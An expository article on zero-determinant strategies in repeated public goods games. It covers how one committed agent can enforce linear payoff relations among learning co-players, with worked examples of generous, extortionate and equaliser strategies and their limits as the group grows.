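# Zero-determinant strategies in repeated public goods games: can one AI agent make learning agents cooperate?

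## What is a repeated public goods game, and what is one agent being asked to do?

A public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits everyone or leave it to the others to contribute. Street lighting is the textbook example, because a neighbour who refuses to contribute still gets the light. Economists run the game with volunteers in the laboratory, and computer scientists use it as a test case for groups of software agents that each pursue their own goal. When the same group plays repeatedly, a player can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds. An old question is how far a single player can use this to get the others to contribute.

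### A single round

Each of n players either contributes 1 to a common pot or contributes nothing. Game theorists call the first choice cooperating and the second defecting. The pot then grows by a factor r, and every player receives an equal share of it, whether or not that player put anything in. A player with j contributing co-players therefore earns

- r(j + 1)/n − 1 by contributing,
- rj/n by defecting.

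The game is a dilemma only if the multiplication factor r is between 1 and n. When r is above 1, the group as a whole gets back more than it puts in. When r is below n, a contributor gets back only r/n from its own contribution, which is less than the 1 it put in. Defecting therefore gives a payoff 1 − r/n higher than contributing. This difference does not depend on j, so it is the same whether everyone else contributes or nobody does.

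The example used from here on has four players and a multiplication factor of 2.4. These values come from an illustration in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014). Every player receives 0.6 units for each unit in the pot.

| Co-players who contribute (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
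| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In every column, a player gains 0.4 by switching from contributing to defecting. The switch takes 0.6 from each of the other three players, 1.8 in all, so the group loses 1.4 overall. If all four defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1.4 they would each get if all contributed. Payoffs range from −0.4 for a lone contributor to 1.8 for a lone defector. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) notes that it is the only one.

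Human volunteers rarely play this way. They usually contribute something, then tend to contribute less as the rounds go by. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (Li and Hao, 2018) reports that r commonly lies between 0.3n and 0.75n in such experiments, so the example's value of 0.6n is within the usual range.

The original papers don't all count payoffs the same way. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014) give each player an endowment of 1 at the start of a round and count it in the payoff of a player who keeps it. This raises every payoff by 1, so universal defection yields 1 instead of 0, full contribution yields 2.4, a lone defector gets 2.8 and a lone contributor gets 0.6. The incentives are the same because the differences between payoffs are unchanged. The ratios do change, so a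 claim that one player earns twice as much as another is hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

### The same group, many rounds

In a single round, nobody can respond to a defection. With more rounds to come, a player can base its contribution on what the others did, so a defector may later lose what it saved by defecting. This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. By the folk theorem, a game that goes on long enough has many equilibria, and universal defection remains one of them. Li and Hao describe the remaining problem as one of selection: individually rational players may well settle in a bad equilibrium, so something has to bring the group to a good one.

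A player's payoff in the repeated game is its long-run average payoff per round, which is the limit of its average over the first T rounds as T goes to infinity. This payoff depends only on lasting patterns of behaviour, so earning 1.8 in a single lucky round does not change it.

The average does not always settle to a fixed value. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives the example of a player who alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, with each block ending at three times the round number at which the previous one ended. The share of rounds in which this player has cooperated keeps swinging between about three quarters and one quarter. Hilbe and colleagues assume that the average settles, which is reasonable because it does if players occasionally make mistakes. Ueda proves that the main results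 on controlling payoffs hold even without this assumption.

The endless game is also an idealisation, though Hilbe and colleagues show that a long finite game comes close to it. The length of the game still matters for some purposes. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, study two-player games that may stop after any round, and prove that in the standard dilemma no strategy can guarantee exactly equal payoffs unless the game goes on for ever.

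### Strategies that look back one round

A strategy could in principle draw on the whole history of play. Most of the theory uses something much simpler, the memory-one strategy, which gives the probability of contributing as a function of the last round alone. With n players the last round can have 2ⁿ outcomes, 16 in the example, so one might expect a strategy to need 16 probabilities. It needs fewer, because payoffs depend on how many players contributed and never on which ones. All a player has to look at is its own last action and the number j of co-players who contributed, which can be anything from 0 to n − 1. That makes 2n probabilities, or eight for a group of four. (A complete strategy also has to fix the first move. In an endless game with occasional mistakes the first move stops mattering, but without mistakes a group can stay for ever where it started.)

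In the journal version of their paper, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015), Pan and colleagues prove that in endlessly repeated games with many players, a player with a long memory has no advantage over players with a short one. In such games, a learner with a full record of play therefore has no advantage over an agent that looks back only one round. For two players, Dimou and McAvoy prove that any payoff relation a player can enforce can be enforced with a rule that looks back one round, at the opponent's last action and the probabilities the player itself had just used. Memory can still help cooperation when whole populations of strategies evolve, according to *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014).

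The best-known memory-one strategy is tit-for-tat, which comes from the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. It won both computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists the properties Axelrod credited for such successes: never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy to read.

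Tit-for-tat copies a co-player's last action, so it has to be generalised when there are several co-players. One older version uses a threshold, where a player contributes if at least m of the others did in the last round. Hilbe and colleagues argue instead for proportional tit-for-tat. If j of a player's n − 1 co-players contributed in the last round, the player contributes with probability j/(n − 1), regardless of its own last action. In the four-player example, the probabilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as j goes from 0 to 3. With two players, the rule is ordinary tit-for-tat.

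Suppose that one player in the example uses proportional tit-for-tat, two others always contribute and the fourth always defects. The first player sees two contributors among its three co-players in every round, so it contributes two thirds of the time. On average the pot receives 2⅔ contributions, and each player's share of it is 1.6. The defector keeps all of its share, the two steady contributors are left with 0.6 each after contributing, and the tit-for-tat player averages about 0.93. The mean payoff of its three co-players is also about 0.93. A player who follows this rule always ends up with exactly the average payoff of its co-players, whatever they do.

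### One committed agent among learners

Suppose a developer controls one of the four players, called the committed agent. The developer chooses its strategy before deployment and does not change it afterwards. The other three players, called learners, belong to other people, and each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff. The developer cannot pay the learners, fine them or rewrite their code, and can influence them only through the eight probabilities that make up the committed agent's strategy.

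There are two reasons for the agent to commit to a strategy instead of learning like the others. First, learning for oneself is part of the problem. Dimou and McAvoy point to work on reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually shifts towards whatever has earned it more. In that work, players who each improve their own payoff step by step end up in inefficient equilibria, and a fourth learner would most likely drift the same way. Second, commitment changes the order of play. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, compare it to moving first, because the fixed player has already chosen and the others adapt towards their best replies. Ueda concludes that cooperation no longer has to come from the players' rationality, since their learning can produce it, and that the problem becomes one of controlling other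 agents.

The drawback is that the developer has to choose the agent's strategy before knowing who the others are or how they learn. Another line of research avoids this by having the agent model its opponent and adjust to it, which a committed agent does not do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA, a 2018 method in which each learning agent accounts for how its actions will change the other's next update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat on their own, which surprised the researchers.

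The committed agent does at least keep its strategy fixed. *AI Finds A Way* explains that learning among other learners is hard because each agent's best strategy shifts whenever another agent changes. With two players, this difficulty disappears for the learner if the other player commits to a fixed strategy. In the group of four, one agent's commitment removes only part of the difficulty, since each learner still faces two others whose strategies are changing.

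The strategy also has to be conditional. If the agent contributes every round regardless of what the others do, each learner still gains 0.4 per round by defecting. Once all three learn to defect, they get 0.6 each per round while the agent loses 0.4. *Awareness in collective decision-making* describes another way to move a population towards cooperation, which is to introduce a committed minority of cooperators, who may be people or AI bots. A developer with only one agent has no such group, so the agent has to influence the learners through how it responds to them.

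For a long time there was good reason to doubt that one player's responses could do much in a group. Hilbe and colleagues give the two usual arguments, that larger groups make it harder to keep track of everyone's reputation and that each member has less influence on the rest. The payoffs illustrate the second argument. When one player defects against three contributors, proportional tit-for-tat cuts the agent's contributions by a third, which lowers the defector's payoff by 0.2 per round, half of the 0.4 it gained by defecting. If the group grows to twelve with r still at 2.4, a defector gains 0.8 and the agent's response takes away less than 0.02. The agent also can't single out the defector, because withholding its contribution reduces the steady contributors' payoffs by exactly as much.

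*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* states that in large groups "an individual player has very limited control over co-players". On this view, successful communities need central institutions that can make people cooperate. William Press and Freeman Dyson reopened the question in 2012, when they found that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. Pan and colleagues, and then Hilbe and colleagues, showed that such strategies also exist in public goods games. But the earlier pessimism had some basis. In their 2015 paper, Hilbe and colleagues simulated a player with a fixed strategy among players who adapted theirs, with r at 2. The fixed player's strategy shaped what the others learned in small groups. In groups of eight it made little difference unless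 the player contributed unconditionally, in which case the others mostly defected.

Whether the developer's plan works depends on three separate questions. What payoffs can the agent enforce, whatever the others do? Do those payoffs give each learner a reason to contribute, even if it cares only about its own payoff? And do the learners actually learn to contribute?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Proportional tit-for-tat makes the agent's payoff equal to the average payoff of its co-players, yet the lone defector in the worked example lowered that average and still earned 1.6, more than the 1.4 it would have earned by contributing like everyone else. Even a strategy that made defection unprofitable would have to work on learners that never see the table of payoffs. Each learner tries something, looks at what it earned and adjusts, while the others do the same,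 and it may start in a group where nobody contributes.

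## How can one player force a relation between everyone's payoffs?

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a memory-one strategy to force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Their proof uses a determinant, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant. Researchers had studied memory-one strategies for years without noticing how much control they can give a single player. A shorter proof, which appeared soon afterwards, shows more clearly how this control works and extends easily to groups.

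### The determinant that vanishes

Suppose that an agent and one opponent each choose their move based only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes: both cooperated, only the agent did, only the opponent did, or neither did. The two strategies together determine the probability that each outcome follows any other or repeats, so the game is a random process with four states. Over a long game, this process usually spends a fixed share of the rounds in each state. A player's average payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the four states, each weighted by that state's share.

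The shares depend on both players' strategies, and so, generally, do the average payoffs. Press and Dyson found a way to separate the two strategies. They wrote a player's average payoff as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, here with four rows and four columns. Dividing by the second determinant makes the shares add up to 1. In the first determinant's table, the last column holds the player's payoffs in the four states. Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged, and after two such steps one of the other columns contains only the agent's own probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the two that apply after it has cooperated. The opponent has no influence on this column.

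The last column can also hold a weighted sum of both players' payoffs plus a constant. The determinant then gives the same combination of their average payoffs. The agent chooses its probabilities so that its own column is proportional to the last one. A determinant with two proportional columns is zero, so this combination of average payoffs is zero whatever the opponent does.

Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. Press and Dyson use the conventional payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. In the order of outcomes given above, tit-for-tat cooperates with probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from the first two gives the column 0, −1, 1, 0. The agent's payoff minus the opponent's in the same four outcomes is 0, −5, 5, 0. The first column is a fifth of the second, so the two players' average payoffs must be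 equal. Other weights give unequal links, though Press and Dyson remark that anyone who knew only this example might have thought the link had to be fair.

Pan and colleagues extended the argument to public goods games. With four players there are 16 outcomes, so the table has 16 rows and 16 columns, but each player still has one column that it alone controls. If a player sets this column equal to a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs plus a constant, the determinant is zero, as before.

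The method needs a process with a single set of long-run shares, which two tit-for-tat players don't produce. They cooperate for ever if both start by cooperating, defect for ever if both start by defecting, and take turns defecting if they start differently. Press and Dyson's formula then divides zero by zero. They also needed separate arguments for opponents who remember more than one round, or who change their strategy too fast for the process to settle.

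### The same result without determinants

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) gives a proof that avoids these difficulties. Later papers call its central step Akin's lemma, although Akin credits the result and its proof to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

The proof tracks one quantity, the agent's probability of contributing. If the agent has just contributed and its strategy gives 0.8 as the probability of contributing again, the probability falls from 1 to 0.8, a change of -0.2. If the agent has just defected and its strategy gives 0.3, the probability rises from 0 to 0.3, a change of 0.3. For every entry in a memory-one strategy, the change is the entry minus 1 after a contribution and the entry itself after a defection. These changes form the agent's own column of the determinant.

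Let q(t) be the probability, calculated before the game starts, that the agent contributes in round t. The expected change from one round to the next is q(t + 1) − q(t). When these changes are added up over M rounds, all the terms in between cancel, and the total is

q(M + 1) − q(1).

Both terms are probabilities, so the total lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. The average change per round is therefore at most 1/M in either direction, and it goes to zero as the game gets longer, a result known as Akin's lemma.

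The proof assumes almost nothing about the opponents. The changes in the agent's probability average out to zero for any number of opponents, even if they remember the whole game, change their strategies every round or follow no rule at all. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda and Tanaka, 2020) extends the lemma to games with many players and many actions, including games in which players cannot see each other's actions directly.

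So far this concerns only how often the agent contributes. To extend it to payoffs, the agent makes each change proportional to a quantity calculated from the payoffs of the round just played. Since the changes average zero, that quantity must too.

### The formula for a group

Hilbe and colleagues use this idea to tie the average payoff of the co-players to the agent's own payoff. The relation they enforce is

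co-players' average = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l.

The slope s is the amount by which the co-players' average payoff rises when the agent's own payoff rises by 1. If the agent earns the baseline payoff l, its co-players also earn l on average. When s is 1, the baseline drops out and the agent earns the same as its co-players do on average.

Payoffs in a single round usually don't lie on this line. The shortfall is the amount by which the co-players' average payoff falls below it, and is negative when their average is above the line. A zero-determinant strategy changes the agent's contribution probability by φ times the shortfall, where φ is a positive constant. The agent therefore becomes more likely to contribute after a round in which the co-players earned too little, which helps them at its own expense, and less likely after a round in which they earned too much. Correcting for the last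 round is enough, so the agent doesn't need to track payoffs over the whole game.

To write the strategy out, let aⱼ be the payoff from contributing when j co-players contribute, and bⱼ the payoff from defecting. In the public goods game, the probability of contributing in the next round is

- after contributing: 1 + φ[(1 − s)(l − aⱼ) − (n − 1 − j)/(n − 1)],
- after defecting: φ[(1 − s)(l − bⱼ) + j/(n − 1)].

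The first term in each bracket compares the agent's own payoff with the baseline, and the second is the agent's lead over its co-players' average payoff. Everyone gets the same share of the pot, so a defector earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same round. An agent that contributed therefore trails its co-players' average by the fraction of them that defected, and an agent that defected leads by the fraction that contributed. Hilbe and colleagues give a more general version for other social dilemmas, in which the second term also includes the payoff difference between a defector and a contributor.

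Although s, l and φ are called free parameters, all 2n results must lie between 0 and 1 because they are probabilities. This rules out many combinations of s and l, and more of them in larger groups. For a feasible combination, φ must be small enough. φ determines how strongly the agent reacts to a shortfall, and so how quickly average payoffs approach the line, but it doesn't change the line itself.

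### A generous agent in the group of four

A strategy is generous if its baseline is the payoff from full cooperation, which is 1.4 in the group of four, and its slope is between 0 and 1. The agent then never earns more than its co-players' average payoff. Hilbe and colleagues set s to 2/3 and φ to 1/2, which gives the following probabilities of contributing.

| Co-players who contributed (j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
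|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent contributed | 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 1 |
| After the agent defected | 0.233 | 0.3 | 0.367 | 0.433 |

To see how one entry is calculated, suppose that the agent and two co-players contributed, while the third co-player defected. The contributors earned 0.8 each and the defector earned 1.8, so the co-players' average was 1.133. On the line, their average would be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 1.4 = 1, so they earned 0.133 too much. The agent lowers its probability of contributing in the next round by half of this amount, from 1 to 0.933.

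The agent responds mildly to defection. Even if it contributed while all three co-players defected, it contributes again with probability 0.8. If everyone defected, it contributes in the next round almost a quarter of the time.

An equivalent way to run this strategy is to roll a 30-sided die. On 17 of the sides, the agent repeats its own last action. On 7, it contributes regardless of what happened. On the remaining 6, it picks one co-player at random and copies that player's last action. If the agent has just defected and two of its three co-players contributed, it contributes on the 7 sides where it always does and, on average, on two thirds of the 6 sides where it copies. That is 11 sides out of 30, so it contributes with probability of about 0.367.

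The parameter φ controls how often the agent repeats its own last action. Raising φ from 1/2 to 15/13, the largest value that works here, removes the 17 sides of the die on which the agent repeats itself. That leaves a 13-sided die, with 7 sides for contributing and 6 for copying. The agent now ignores its own last action and responds faster, but it enforces exactly the same payoff relation.

### Why the probabilities rise in equal steps

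Both rows of the table rise by the same amount, 0.067, for each further co-player who contributed. The difference between the rows is also the same in every column, 0.567. Call the step d and the difference m. In their 2015 paper, Hilbe and colleagues prove that this pattern characterises the zero-determinant strategies of the public goods game: a memory-one strategy belongs to the class if and only if d and m are constant. (There is one degenerate exception. A player that repeats its first action for ever has d = 0 and m = 1, which fits the pattern, but it enforces nothing.) In terms of the earlier parameters,

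- d = φ[1/(n − 1) − (1 − s)r/n],
- m = 1 − φ[1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n)].

An agent in a group of four chooses eight probabilities, but a zero-determinant strategy has only three free numbers: d, m and the probability of contributing after everyone defected. The other five probabilities follow from these. A strategy drawn at random would practically never be zero-determinant. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) describes the two-player case, where a player chooses four probabilities and a zero-determinant strategy also has three free numbers. In larger groups, a player has more probabilities to set, but the number of free numbers in a zero-determinant strategy stays at three.

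The reason for the pattern becomes clear from the averages. Let q be the share of rounds in which the agent contributes over a long game, and J the average number of co-players who contribute. Let p₀ be the probability of contributing after everyone defected. With equal steps, the average probability of contributing is p₀ + mq + dJ. In the long run this must equal q itself, so

q = (p₀ + dJ)/(1 − m).

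In the example, q is (7 + 2J)/13. The agent contributes in 54% of rounds if its co-players never contribute, and in every round if they always do. Average payoffs in a public goods game depend only on average contributions, so a linear relation between q and J is also a linear relation between the agent's payoff and the co-players' average payoff.

Without equal steps, the payoffs can depend on how the co-players' contributions are distributed over the rounds. Take an agent that contributes only if at least two co-players contributed in the last round, one of the older threshold versions of tit-for-tat. If one co-player always contributes and the other two never do, this agent never contributes. The co-players' average payoff is then 0.27, and the agent's is 0.6. If all three co-players contribute together in every third round, the average number of contributors among them is still one, but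 the agent contributes a third of the time and both averages are 0.47. The generous agent contributes in 69% of the rounds in both cases, so its average payoff and the co-players' are the same in each.

An agent that always contributes also passes the test, with d = 0 and m = 0, and so does one that always defects. Both therefore enforce a linear relation. In the group of four, an unconditional defector earns 0.6J on average and its co-players earn 0.6J − J/3, so their average is always 4/9 of the defector's payoff. Since even these simple strategies enforce a relation, the developer's concern is which relation the agent enforces. Whether unconditional strategies enforce a linear relation also depends on the game. Chen and colleagues show that in the two-player dilemma they do so only if the gain from defecting is the same whatever the opponent does. The conventional payoffs don't meet this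 condition, since the gain is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. In the public goods game the gain is constant by construction.

### Testing the relation on different co-players

Suppose the generous agent plays in the group from the earlier tit-for-tat example, where two co-players always contribute and the third never does. J is 2, so the agent contributes in 11/13 of the rounds, about 85%. The pot receives 2.846 contributions on average, and each player's share is 1.708. The two steady contributors earn 0.708 each, the defector earns 1.708, and the agent earns 0.862. The co-players' average is 1.041, which matches the value given by the line, 2/3 × 0.862 + 1/3 × 1.4.

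The relation also holds if the co-players respond to the agent and coordinate with each other. Suppose all three agree to contribute in the round after the agent defects and to defect in the round after it contributes. J is now 3(1 − q), and solving the equation for q gives 13/19, or 68%. The agent earns 0.295 and its co-players earn 0.663 each, which matches the line. The co-players' coordination changes only where on the line the group ends up.

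Hilbe and colleagues tested the example with 10,000 randomly drawn memory-one strategies for the co-players, and the plotted payoffs follow the predicted line. Their proof is more general, since it allows the co-players any strategy, including a joint one.

A co-player might also use a zero-determinant strategy, but to enforce a different relation. Ueda and Tanaka prove that there are always payoffs that satisfy all the enforced relations together. Suppose the generous agent plays with three users of proportional tit-for-tat. Each of the three ends up with the average payoff of the others, which is possible only if all four payoffs are equal. The generous agent's relation then allows only a payoff of 1.4 each, and the group reaches full cooperation in the long run even if everyone starts by defecting. If the fourth player used proportional tit-for-tat too, any equal payoffs would satisfy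 all four relations, and the group would end up in full cooperation or full defection, depending on where it started and on chance.

Ueda and Tanaka point out that a player with only two actions can enforce at most one relation, whatever probabilities it chooses. In the public goods game, the developer therefore gets one equation for four payoffs, which does not determine how the three co-players' payoffs are divided among them. In the group with one defector, the defector earned one unit more than each steady contributor, but the three co-players' average was still exactly the value the relation required.

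### Control over the total as well as the average

Real games end, so it matters how quickly payoffs approach the line. The cancelling sum in the proof implies that after M rounds, the expected average payoffs are within 1/(φM) of the line, as Hilbe and colleagues show. For the generous agent with φ = 1/2, this bound is 2/M, or 0.02 after 100 rounds. With φ at its largest value, the bound is less than half of that.

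The calculation changes if the game may stop after any round, because early rounds carry more weight and the first move still affects the players' payoffs. For two players, Dimou and McAvoy show that a player can enforce a relation exactly when it can correct for any outcome in the next round. They also give a formula for how likely the game must be to continue for this to work. A player can enforce fewer relations when the game is likely to end soon.

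For games without a fixed end, Ueda proved in October 2026 that a zero-determinant strategy keeps the expected deviation from its linear payoff relation, added up over all rounds so far, below a fixed limit at every point in the game. Ueda argued that the usual description of these strategies, that they enforce a linear relation between long-run average payoffs, understates what they do. A relation between averages alone would allow large deviations in total. If the co-players' total payoff drifted away from the line by the square root of the number of rounds, they would be 1,000 units ahead after a million rounds, yet their average would still approach the line.

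In the public goods game, the limit on the total deviation is 1/φ, which is 2 for the generous agent. Suppose this agent contributes in the first round and its co-players never contribute. Its probability of contributing falls from 1 towards 7/13, a total change of −6/13. Dividing the size of this change by φ shows that each co-player ends up 0.92 units above the line in total. Almost all of this deviation comes from the first few rounds, so the total is still 0.92 after a million rounds. Proportional tit-for-tat has φ = 1, so an agent using it can expect to fall behind its co-players' average by at most 1 unit in total, the cost of a single contribution.

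How new Ueda's result is depends on the game. Akin's version of the lemma already avoids assuming that averages converge, although Ueda presents earlier proofs as relying on that assumption. For games with two actions, the bound on the total also follows from multiplying Hilbe and colleagues' bound by the number of rounds. Ueda's proof covers any finite number of players and actions, and it treats the player as controlling the total, whereas earlier work looked at the average.

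All of these limits apply to expected payoffs. In a single game, the agent's random choices add noise that accumulates over the rounds. For the generous agent with φ = 1/2, the standard deviation of the total can be as large as the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the expected average is within 0.0002 of the line, but the average in a single game may easily miss it by several thousandths. Ueda's numerical check therefore averages over a million simulated games. It tests a two-player strategy that fixes the opponent's average payoff at 2, with a limit of 3 on the total deviation, against an opponent who plays at random. The averaged total stays within the limit.

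Ueda concludes that strategies with a smaller limit are more powerful, but leaves open how to find them in general. In the group of four, the generous agent lowers its limit from 2 to 0.87 by using the 13-sided die, because it then never repeats its own last action merely to repeat it.

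## Which payoff relations can one player enforce as the group grows?

The generous agent in the group of four enforces a slope of 2/3 and a baseline of 1.4. It could enforce many other combinations of slope and baseline, but not all. Hilbe and colleagues identified the combinations one player can enforce in a group of any size, and Pan and colleagues independently found the main limits for the public goods game. A player can always make its payoff equal to the others' average payoff. It has less freedom to enforce relations that favour itself or the others, and this freedom shrinks as the group grows.

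### Where the limits come from

The limits exist because the 2n numbers in a strategy are probabilities. After the agent contributes, its probability of contributing again starts at 1, so the correction can only lower it. The agent lowers it when its co-players have earned more than the line allows, so every outcome in which the agent contributes must lie on or above the line, with the co-players' average payoff on the vertical axis. After the agent defects, the probability starts at 0 and can only rise, so every outcome in which it defects must lie on or below the line. If both conditions hold, a small enough φ keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

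A player can enforce a linear relation between payoffs if one of its actions never puts the payoffs above the line and another never puts them below it. In *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, Ueda and Fujita (2025) state this test for any number of players and any finite number of actions.

In the public goods game, payoffs change in equal steps as more co-players contribute, so it is enough to check the cases where none or all of them contribute. For four players and r = 2.4, that leaves four outcomes.

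| Agent | Co-players | Agent's payoff | Co-players' average | Where the outcome must lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contributes | all defect | −0.4 | 0.6 | on or above the line |
| contributes | all contribute | 1.4 | 1.4 | on or above the line |
| defects | all defect | 0 | 0 | on or below the line |
| defects | all contribute | 1.8 | 0.8 | on or below the line |

A slope above 1 would put either full cooperation or universal defection on the wrong side. For slopes below 1, the conditions of Hilbe and colleagues are

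- 0 ≤ l ≤ r − 1,
- r(n − 1)/n − 1/(1 − s) ≤ l ≤ r/n − 1 + 1/(1 − s).

The first condition keeps the baseline l between the payoffs when everyone defects and when everyone cooperates. The second involves the payoffs of a lone defector, r(n − 1)/n, and of a lone contributor, r/n − 1. In the example, this second condition is 1.8 − 1/(1 − s) ≤ l ≤ 1/(1 − s) − 0.4. The lowest slope s that satisfies it is 1/11, which requires a baseline of 0.7.

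A longer memory would not remove these limits. If the co-players always contribute, the payoffs lie on the line segment between (1.4, 1.4) and (1.8, 0.8) whatever strategy the agent uses, and their position depends only on how often the agent contributes. If the co-players never contribute, the payoffs lie on the segment between (−0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0). An enforced line must cross both segments, and the lines that do are exactly those that meet the conditions.

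### Fair strategies always exist

A line with slope 1 passes the test for every n and r. Hilbe and colleagues prove that fair strategies, which enforce such a line, exist for any group size in every infinitely repeated social dilemma of the kind they study.

In a large group, proportional tit-for-tat still equalises the agent's payoff with the co-players' average, but almost entirely by changing the agent's own payoff. With a hundred players and r still at 2.4, a contribution lowers the agent's payoff by 0.976 and raises each co-player's by only 0.024, compared with 0.6 in the group of four.

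### Extortion and generosity have the same limit

An extortionate strategy has a baseline of 0, so its line passes through the outcome in which everyone defects. The limit on its slope s comes from the outcome in which the agent defects and all the others contribute, which earns the agent 1.8 and the others 0.8 each. This point must not lie above the line, so s must be at least 0.8/1.8, or 4/9. The extortion factor 1/s is therefore at most 2.25.

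For any group with r above n/(n − 1), the same reasoning gives

- smallest slope: s = ((n − 1)r − n)/((n − 1)r),
- largest extortion factor: (n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n).

If r is n/(n − 1) or less, contributors who face a lone defector break even or lose, and the extortion factor has no upper limit. For larger r, Pan and colleagues found the same limit as the one given here. They compare the extortioner's surplus with the others' total surplus instead of their average, so their figures must be multiplied by n − 1 to match.

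An agent reaches the ceiling by never contributing, which leaves its co-players with 4/9 of its payoff on average. No extortionate strategy can therefore secure a larger multiple than plain defection.

At the smallest slope, the agent no longer responds to its co-players, because d, the step by which its probability of contributing rises for each further contributor, is zero. An extortionate strategy also never contributes after everyone has defected. With d at zero, it therefore keeps defecting after its first defection, whatever the others do. An agent that responds to its co-players has to use a smaller extortion factor.

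Pan and colleagues give an example for three players with r = 1.6, in which the strategy's factor is 15.8 and the ceiling is 16. The strategy contributes with probability 0.86 or 0.87 after contributing and at most 0.01 after defecting, so the co-players' actions hardly influence it.

Generous strategies have the same smallest slope, for a symmetric reason. Their line passes through full cooperation, and it is restricted by the outcome in which the agent contributes alone, earning −0.4 while the others earn 0.6. An agent that always contributes has exactly this slope. Its payoff always falls 2.25 times as far below the full-cooperation payoff of 1.4 as its co-players' average payoff does. This limits how generous the developer can make the agent while keeping it responsive.

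Generous and extortionate strategies can be very similar. If the generous agent from the earlier example keeps s = 2/3 and φ = 1/2 but changes its baseline from 1.4 to 0, each of its eight probabilities falls by 0.233. The agent still responds just as strongly to each additional contributor, but it is now extortionate, with a factor of 1.5.

### Fixing a payoff outright

An equaliser fixes the co-players' average payoff, so the agent has to offset whatever they gain through their own contributions by contributing less. It can't do this in the example, because the co-players' average rises by 0.8 when all three switch from defecting to contributing, even if the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower it by only 0.6 by switching from contributing to defecting.

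The two effects balance when r equals n/(n − 2), and above that value no equaliser exists. Hilbe et al. and Pan et al. both find this limit. For four players the limit is r = 2, at which the agent can fix the co-players' average payoff only at 0.5. At r = 1.5 it can choose any value from 0.125 to 0.375. If r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 for four players, it can choose any value from the payoff of universal defection to that of full cooperation.

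Pan and colleagues also prove that a player using a zero-determinant strategy cannot fix its own payoff in this game. No other strategy can fix it either, because the player earns at most 0 if the others never contribute and at least r − 1, which is more than 0, if they always contribute.

The rule does not hold in every game. Dimou and McAvoy describe a two-player game in which one action gives the player −1 or −2 and the other gives 1 or 2, depending on the opponent. The player guarantees itself an average payoff of 0 by playing both actions equally often.

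### What happens as the group grows

Each entry in the table below gives the largest extortion factor available to one player, followed by the averages an equaliser can fix. "Any" means the whole range from universal defection to full cooperation, and "some" means part of that range.

| Players | r = 1.2 | r = 1.6 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no limit; any | 16; some | 2.67; some |
| 4 | no limit; any | 6; some | 2.25; none |
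| 8 | 21; some | 3.5; none | 1.91; none |
| 20 | 8.14; none | 2.92; none | 1.78; none |
| very many | 6; none | 2.67; none | 1.71; none |

As the group grows, equalisers soon disappear, while the extortion factor levels off at r/(r − 1). This is the ratio of a lone defector's payoff, r, to each contributor's payoff, r − 1, in a very large group.

Despite the high figures on the left, an extortioner there has little to take, because full cooperation with r = 1.2 yields only 0.2 per player. Pan and colleagues also make this point and recommend raising r as a defence against extortion.

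The last row also depends on keeping r fixed as the group grows, but in laboratory experiments r usually rises with group size. If r stays at 0.6n, as in the example, the largest extortion factor falls to 1.31 for eight players and 1.10 for twenty, and it tends to 1. Each contribution then gives every member 0.6 whatever the group's size, so as the group grows, the total return from the others' contributions becomes much larger than the one-unit difference in payoff between a defector and a contributor.

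### Several players with a joint strategy

A developer might control more than one member of the group. Hilbe and colleagues study alliances of k players who all use the same zero-determinant strategy. Each ally enforces its own relation with the rest of the group, and adding these relations together gives one between the allies' average payoff and the outsiders' average payoff. The baseline stays the same, but the slope becomes

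(s(n − 1) − (k − 1))/(n − k).

This is lower than s whenever s is below 1. Each ally's co-players include the other allies, who on average earn as much as it does, so the difference that each ally enforces comes entirely from the outsiders' payoffs.

In the group of four, an alliance of two raises the largest extortion factor from 2.25 to 6. Plain defection again gives the same figure, since two defectors who face two contributors earn 1.2 each and leave them 0.2 each. Three allies face no limit. In general, an alliance faces no limit if it makes up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, which is 58% for r = 2.4. At that size, the outsiders earn nothing on balance when the allies defect, even if all the outsiders contribute.

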